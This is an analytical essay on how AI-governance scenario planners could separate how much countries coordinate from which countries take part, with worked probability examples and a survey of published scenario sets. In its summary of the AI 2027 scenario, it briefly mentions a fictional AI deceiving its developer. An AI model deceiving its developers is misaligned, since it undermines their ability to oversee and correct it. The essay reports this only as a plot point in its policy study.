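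Ministers from Southeast Asia have asked for measures that neither camp puts first. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a discussion at the New Delhi summit in which Josephine Teo of Singapore called for better testing tools and an update of the research priorities that scientists had agreed on in Singapore. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia wanted lasting institutions. Neither request requires a country to choose between the United States and China, although Singapore helped found Pax Silica and Malaysia has signed the WAICO agreement.

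A few middle powers have more leverage. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that American chip companies need, so they could demand a say in either kind of plan. MacAskill suggests that America's allies first form a coalition among themselves and then bargain with Washington, threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment if necessary. Four of the eight allies on MacAskill's list, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, signed the Paris Call in November without the United States. Senegal has no comparable leverage and would depend on others to reserve it a place.

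## Adding membership to scenario axes

MacAskill's allied AGI project and Tegmark's jointly enforced standards would both score high on a scale of international coordination, but China would help design only the standards. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates what a planner loses by averaging over the two scenarios.

Suppose that if coordination is high in 2030, it is 70% likely to mean an allied bloc and 30% likely to mean an arrangement that includes both the United States and China. The planner puts the risk of a severe AI accident at 12% with the bloc and 4% with both powers. The average is

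0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%.

The 9.6% risk is an average across two worlds. The risk is a quarter higher than average in the bloc world and less than half the average in the world with both powers.

A government that must choose a policy now, and cannot change it later, should still work with the average of 9.6%. Relying on the average loses something only if the government could have adapted. Imagine an emergency programme that halves the accident risk but has drawbacks as bad as five percentage points of risk. On average it cuts the risk by 4.8 points, so a government using the average would turn it down. A government that waited to see who had joined would run the programme in the bloc world, where it cuts the risk by 6 points, and skip it in the other, where it cuts the risk by 2. Waiting therefore brings a modest average gain of 0.7 points.

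A single scale can also hide a trend. If the chance that high coordination includes both powers rises from 30% to 60%, the average risk falls from 9.6% to 7.2%, but a planner who tracks only the amount of coordination would see no change.

All this depends on the gap between the two risks. If they were 9% and 8%, membership would hardly matter, and the race models allow for cases in which a bloc with a long lead is safer. Published estimates are scarce. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. *AI 2040* gives such a deal a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the deal. No matching figure exists for an allied bloc,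 so his estimate cannot replace the invented ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a pact with China would be safe.

### Four designs

A planner can record membership in several ways. A good method separates futures that turn out differently, lets two forecasters reach the same answer from public evidence, and keeps the number of scenarios small.

The simplest design is a single scale of amount, with low, medium and high coordination. It produces three scenarios and has the averaging problem.

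Adding a yes-or-no question about rival inclusion doubles the three scenarios to six. It is better to ask whether both powers belong to an arrangement that requires its members to give something up than whether they share any forum, because both belong to the UN Dialogue and would share a forum in almost every future. Membership in a more demanding arrangement is hard to reconcile with low coordination, which leaves five workable scenarios.

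A list of structures gives more detail than asking only whether rivals are included: no arrangement, one bloc, two blocs, a pact between the two powers, or a universal arrangement. Combining these five structures with three levels of coordination gives fifteen scenarios, or thirteen after the planner removes the two that pair no arrangement with medium or high coordination. The list also separates one bloc from two, which matters because an allied embargo would have less effect if China's group had its own suppliers and customers.

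The structures can coexist. In December 2026 the world has an American-led bloc, a Chinese-led organisation, a channel between the two powers and a universal forum. So forecasters would need a rule for choosing among them, such as using the structure of the deepest arrangement.

Separate scores for each issue, such as testing, chips or incident reporting, describe this mixture best. But five issues with three levels each make 243 combinations, too many to use as scenarios. A planner could still keep the scores as a record of what has happened, without using them as axes.

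| Design | Separates different outcomes? | Can forecasters code it? | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount only | Poorly at the high end | With difficulty, because they must judge depth | 3 |
| Amount and rival inclusion | Well, if China's absence matters to the harm | Inclusion easily, depth with difficulty | 6, of which 5 are workable |
| Amount and structure | Better, especially for two blocs | With difficulty when structures coexist | 15, of which 13 are workable |
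| A score for each issue | Best | Slowly, but each judgement is narrow | 243 for five issues |

Asking whether coordination includes both rival powers provides the most information for the complexity it adds. A planner who can add only a few scenarios can ask this only where coordination is high. The coordination axis then has three values, which are low coordination, high coordination that does not include both powers, and high coordination that does. Combining these with slow and fast AI progress gives six scenarios instead of four.

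Scenario sets about engineered diseases or escaped AI agents need a membership axis, but a set about manipulative chatbots could leave it out because allies can reduce that harm without China.

### The arrangements of December 2026

Coding the existing arrangements is a way to try out the measures. Depth here runs from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that members talk, endorse or promise, with no known change in behaviour.
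- 1 means that members or their companies do some work they would probably not have done otherwise.
- 2 means that members accept a real cost to respect a limit, such as lost sales.
- 3 means that members accept such a limit and someone checks compliance or punishes breaches.

The compute shares are ranges where the UN panel's figures for 2025 do not separate members from other countries.

| Arrangement | Members | Rival inclusion | Compute share | Depth and reason |
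|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | G7 | No | 75–85% | 1: companies prepare public reports, but no minimum standard applies |
| NAAIMES | 10 | No | 75–85% | 1: institutes run joint tests, but no government must act on them |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan, Netherlands | No | 75–85% | 2: firms in all three countries lose sales to China |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 | No | 75–85% | 0: signatories endorse principles |
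| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | No | 75–85% | 0: signatories share definitions but no control list |
| Paris Call | 9 states | No | Under 10% | 0: the promises are new and have no deadlines |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 states | Yes | 90–100% | 0: nearly everything in it is voluntary |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 193 | Yes | Close to 100% | 0: they produce discussion and evidence, not rules |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | No | 15–25% | 0: the treaty contains no known duty on AI conduct |
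| US–China incident channel | 2 | Yes | 90% | 0: neither side is publicly known to have used it |

The controls on chipmaking equipment are the deepest allied coordination in the table, but a forecaster who searched only for organisations and summit texts would miss them because they have no name, secretariat or published agreement. Japan and the Netherlands began restricting exports of advanced equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States, and each government acts under its own law.

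Scenarios should track membership as well as depth, even though every arrangement in the table that includes both powers scores 0. The table covers only one month, while scenarios cover the years ahead. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Montreal Protocol both placed real limits on rival powers' exports or industries. *AI 2040* puts the chance of a deep deal between Washington and Beijing at up to one in five, which is too high for a planner to leave out.

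### Where two coders could differ

A second coder could reasonably change three of the depth scores. The leading developers had published safety policies before the Hiroshima process opened its questionnaire, so that process might deserve a 0. The incident channel might deserve a 1, since both governments have put it in writing and presumably assigned officials to it. The Paris Call might also deserve a 1 if the coder thinks it has already led some signatories to start work on shared evaluations.

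The two coders would then agree on seven scores out of ten. That sounds better than it is, because most of the scores are 0 and the coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first coder gives seven 0s, two 1s and one 2, while the second gives six 0s, three 1s and one 2. Chance agreement is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49, and kappa is about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

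The same coders would probably agree on rival inclusion for all ten arrangements, so membership is easier to code than the supposedly simple scale of amount. The stricter question, whether an arrangement makes both powers give something up, does depend on depth. But these coders disagree only about scores of 0 and 1, so both would still answer "no" for December 2026.

Compute share depends on what the coder counts. The United States belongs to NAAIMES but did not take part in its latest joint test, and the nine participants together host at most 10% of large-scale computing power. The Paris Call's share would be much larger if the coder also counted the computing power that its American corporate signatories use.

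WAICO has the opposite pattern. Counting only the governments known to have ratified or accepted the agreement would reduce its membership from 38 to 2 (China and Russia). The compute share would still be at least 15%, because China holds most of it.

A few written rules would settle most of these disputes. Coders could count only states, record signatories and ratifying states separately, and name a specific action to justify any depth score above 0. They should also date each entry, because membership can change quickly. WAICO went from no signatories to 37 between June and August 2026.

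### Is this only an axis for US–China relations?

Many scenario sets already include tension between Washington and Beijing. A sceptic could argue that adding membership would measure the same thing twice, because the two powers will make agreements when relations are good, and the United States will turn to its allies when relations are bad.

The two are surely correlated, but they have diverged in both directions. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and about two weeks later it and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration was shallow, so the Cold War offers stronger examples. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the partial nuclear test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They acted partly because the crisis had frightened both governments.

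Good relations do not guarantee an agreement either. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced several trade deals, but neither government's published summary mentioned AI. Leaders may avoid a difficult subject to keep a meeting friendly.

Membership can also change while US–China relations stay the same. The order of 12 June 2026 cut off allied users of Anthropic's models without changing relations between the United States and China. France gathered eight other states for the Paris Call without the United States. Whether the world has one American-led bloc, several allied groups or none depends largely on how the United States treats its allies, which a scale of US–China tension does not measure.

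A planner can check the overlap before building a grid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that relations in 2030 are 40% likely to be good. If they are good, the chance of a deep arrangement with both powers is 60%, and if they are bad it is 10%. Someone who inferred membership from relations would be wrong in

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 22%

of futures. That is enough to justify a separate question. If the chances were instead 95% and 2%, the error would be about 3%, and the sceptic would be right.

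### What published scenario sets do

The UK Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), written around the time of the Bletchley summit, names the "level of international coordination and collaboration on AI" as a key uncertainty. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) scores five scenarios for global cooperation on a scale of 1 to 5. Two score 1, two score 2 and one scores 3.

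The first set therefore never describes a world of high cooperation, with or without China, although the report concludes that a global approach is likely to be part of a better future. This was partly deliberate, as GO-Science left out largely favourable scenarios to give policymakers difficult conditions to test their plans against.

The updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), does include a top score, and it shows the problem more clearly. The low end of its cooperation scale stands for rivalry, fragmentation and conflict. At the high end, competition continues but nations agree on shared standards for governing AI. The Five Eyes in the table are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

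| Scenario | Cooperation score | Who works with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Not stated; governments use more trade controls |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Most countries fall into an American or a Chinese sphere |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes, set safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | Access to the best systems can depend on a country's alignment |
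| Take-Off | 1 | AI alliances multiply, and the Five Eyes get limited, delayed access to American systems |

Cooperation among allies appears in scenarios at both ends of the scale. It contributes to a score of 5 in Augmented Growth, but in Take-Off it occurs alongside an arms race and the score is 1. The scale uses one number for both peace between rivals, which would explain the low score, and shared rules, which would explain the high one.

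Augmented Growth is also unclear about China. GO-Science adds that compliance with wider international baselines is only partial, that shared red lines keep humans involved in most military uses, and that there is growing suspicion that some nations are evading the rules. China could be a reluctant member or a hostile outsider, and a British official would need to know which before deciding whether to share test results with Chinese institutes.

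Adding membership would not necessarily have made either report longer. In 2023 GO-Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme values, which made 32 combinations. Its staff removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that became scenarios. A sixth two-valued axis would have doubled the combinations to 64, but the experts could still have chosen five.

GO-Science's 2026 update added a sixth uncertainty but still published five scenarios. It separated job loss from AI adoption so that one score would no longer mix how widely people use AI with how it affects their work. The same reasoning would support separating how much governments cooperate from which governments cooperate.

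RAND, an American research organisation, uses different axes in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). Pavel, Ke and colleagues interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios. One axis is whether one actor or several develop AGI. The other is the result: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development halts.

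An allied bloc appears in one of the eight scenarios, the "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies". In it, the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips and data, Washington and the EU adopt a common approach to governing AGI, and American power grows. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone, so a quarrel among allies could make the scenario unworkable.

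One axis of this grid is an outcome, which makes the grid less useful for studying membership. The coalition scenario is in the column where the United States gains, so a reader cannot use the scenarios to examine whether such a coalition would succeed or provoke a more dangerous race. Much the same allied policy could lead to "Cold War 2", in which Washington and Beijing each try to deny the other resources and end up with roughly equal AGI. Pavel and colleagues warn that their two axes are not fully independent.

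A pact between the two powers has no obvious place in the grid either. Pavel and colleagues considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the columns where one side gains. Their closest scenario to a joint limit is "The Corked Bottle". In it, the world halts AGI after a malfunction, according to *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND newsletter about the report. Such a halt would require both powers to stop, with or without a signed agreement.

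*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story with two endings. The ending depends on whether the leading American developer slows down after finding signs that its AI is deceiving it. Governments' choices of partner affect the plot but do not determine which ending occurs.

The story still contains useful detail about membership. By May 2027 America's allies know little about the newest models. The developer had agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute see its models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so Britain learns nothing about a model the company uses internally. Someone coding the scenario from the agreement alone would overrate the agreement's depth. In August the White House gives the Five Eyes limited access to build goodwill in case of conflict. American diplomats also consider an arms control treaty with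 China, but officials prefer to extend America's lead.

*AI 2040*, from the same group, follows the path that those officials rejected. The two scenarios come close to a comparison with and without rival inclusion, but they are not a fair test because AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast, and the two differ in much besides membership. A commenter on the announcement understood the authors to expect the treaty to collapse eventually. Planners should therefore specify when an arrangement includes both powers and for how long, since a pact that ends in 2035 might leave the world in a race by 2040.

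Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in whether democracies keep their lead in AI, which the company sees as the best basis for safety talks with China. These two scenarios leave out the possibility of a safety agreement between evenly matched powers.

### Questions that would tell the structures apart

Forecasters need questions that they can settle from public records and whose likely answers differ between structures. Four such questions would cover most of the list.

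1. By 31 December 2027, will at least five signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, besides the United States, require export licences for an item that the group has jointly listed?
2. By 31 December 2028, will at least five WAICO members, besides China, write a WAICO technical standard into law or government purchasing rules?
3. By 31 December 2027, will the American and Chinese governments each publish the same definition of the AI incidents they must report to each other?
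4. By 31 December 2028, will a UN treaty signed by the United States and China, or a binding Security Council resolution, require states to report serious AI incidents?

A "yes" only to the question about licences would suggest one bloc, and a "yes" to the WAICO question as well would suggest two. A shared definition of incidents without a UN rule would point to a pact between the two powers. A UN rule would be evidence of a universal arrangement. If all four answers are "no", there will still be many meetings but little deep coordination.

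The question about incidents sets a fairly low bar, since a definition does not limit anyone's AI. Mutual inspection, such as Chinese inspectors visiting an American data centre or the reverse, would be stronger evidence than any definition. In the *AI 2040* plan, each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they are doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one.

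The averaging example shows how much a good question can help. Start with the invented 30% chance that high coordination includes both powers. Suppose they would publish a shared definition in 60% of those worlds, but in only 10% of the worlds with an allied bloc. A "yes" then raises the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

and lowers the expected accident risk from 9.6% to about 6.2%. A "no" reduces the 30% to 16% and raises the risk to about 10.7%.

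A promise by the two presidents to cooperate on AI would be much weaker evidence. If they would make one in 90% of scenarios where coordination includes both powers and 80% of scenarios with a bloc, the promise would raise the probability that coordination includes both powers only from 30% to about 33%.
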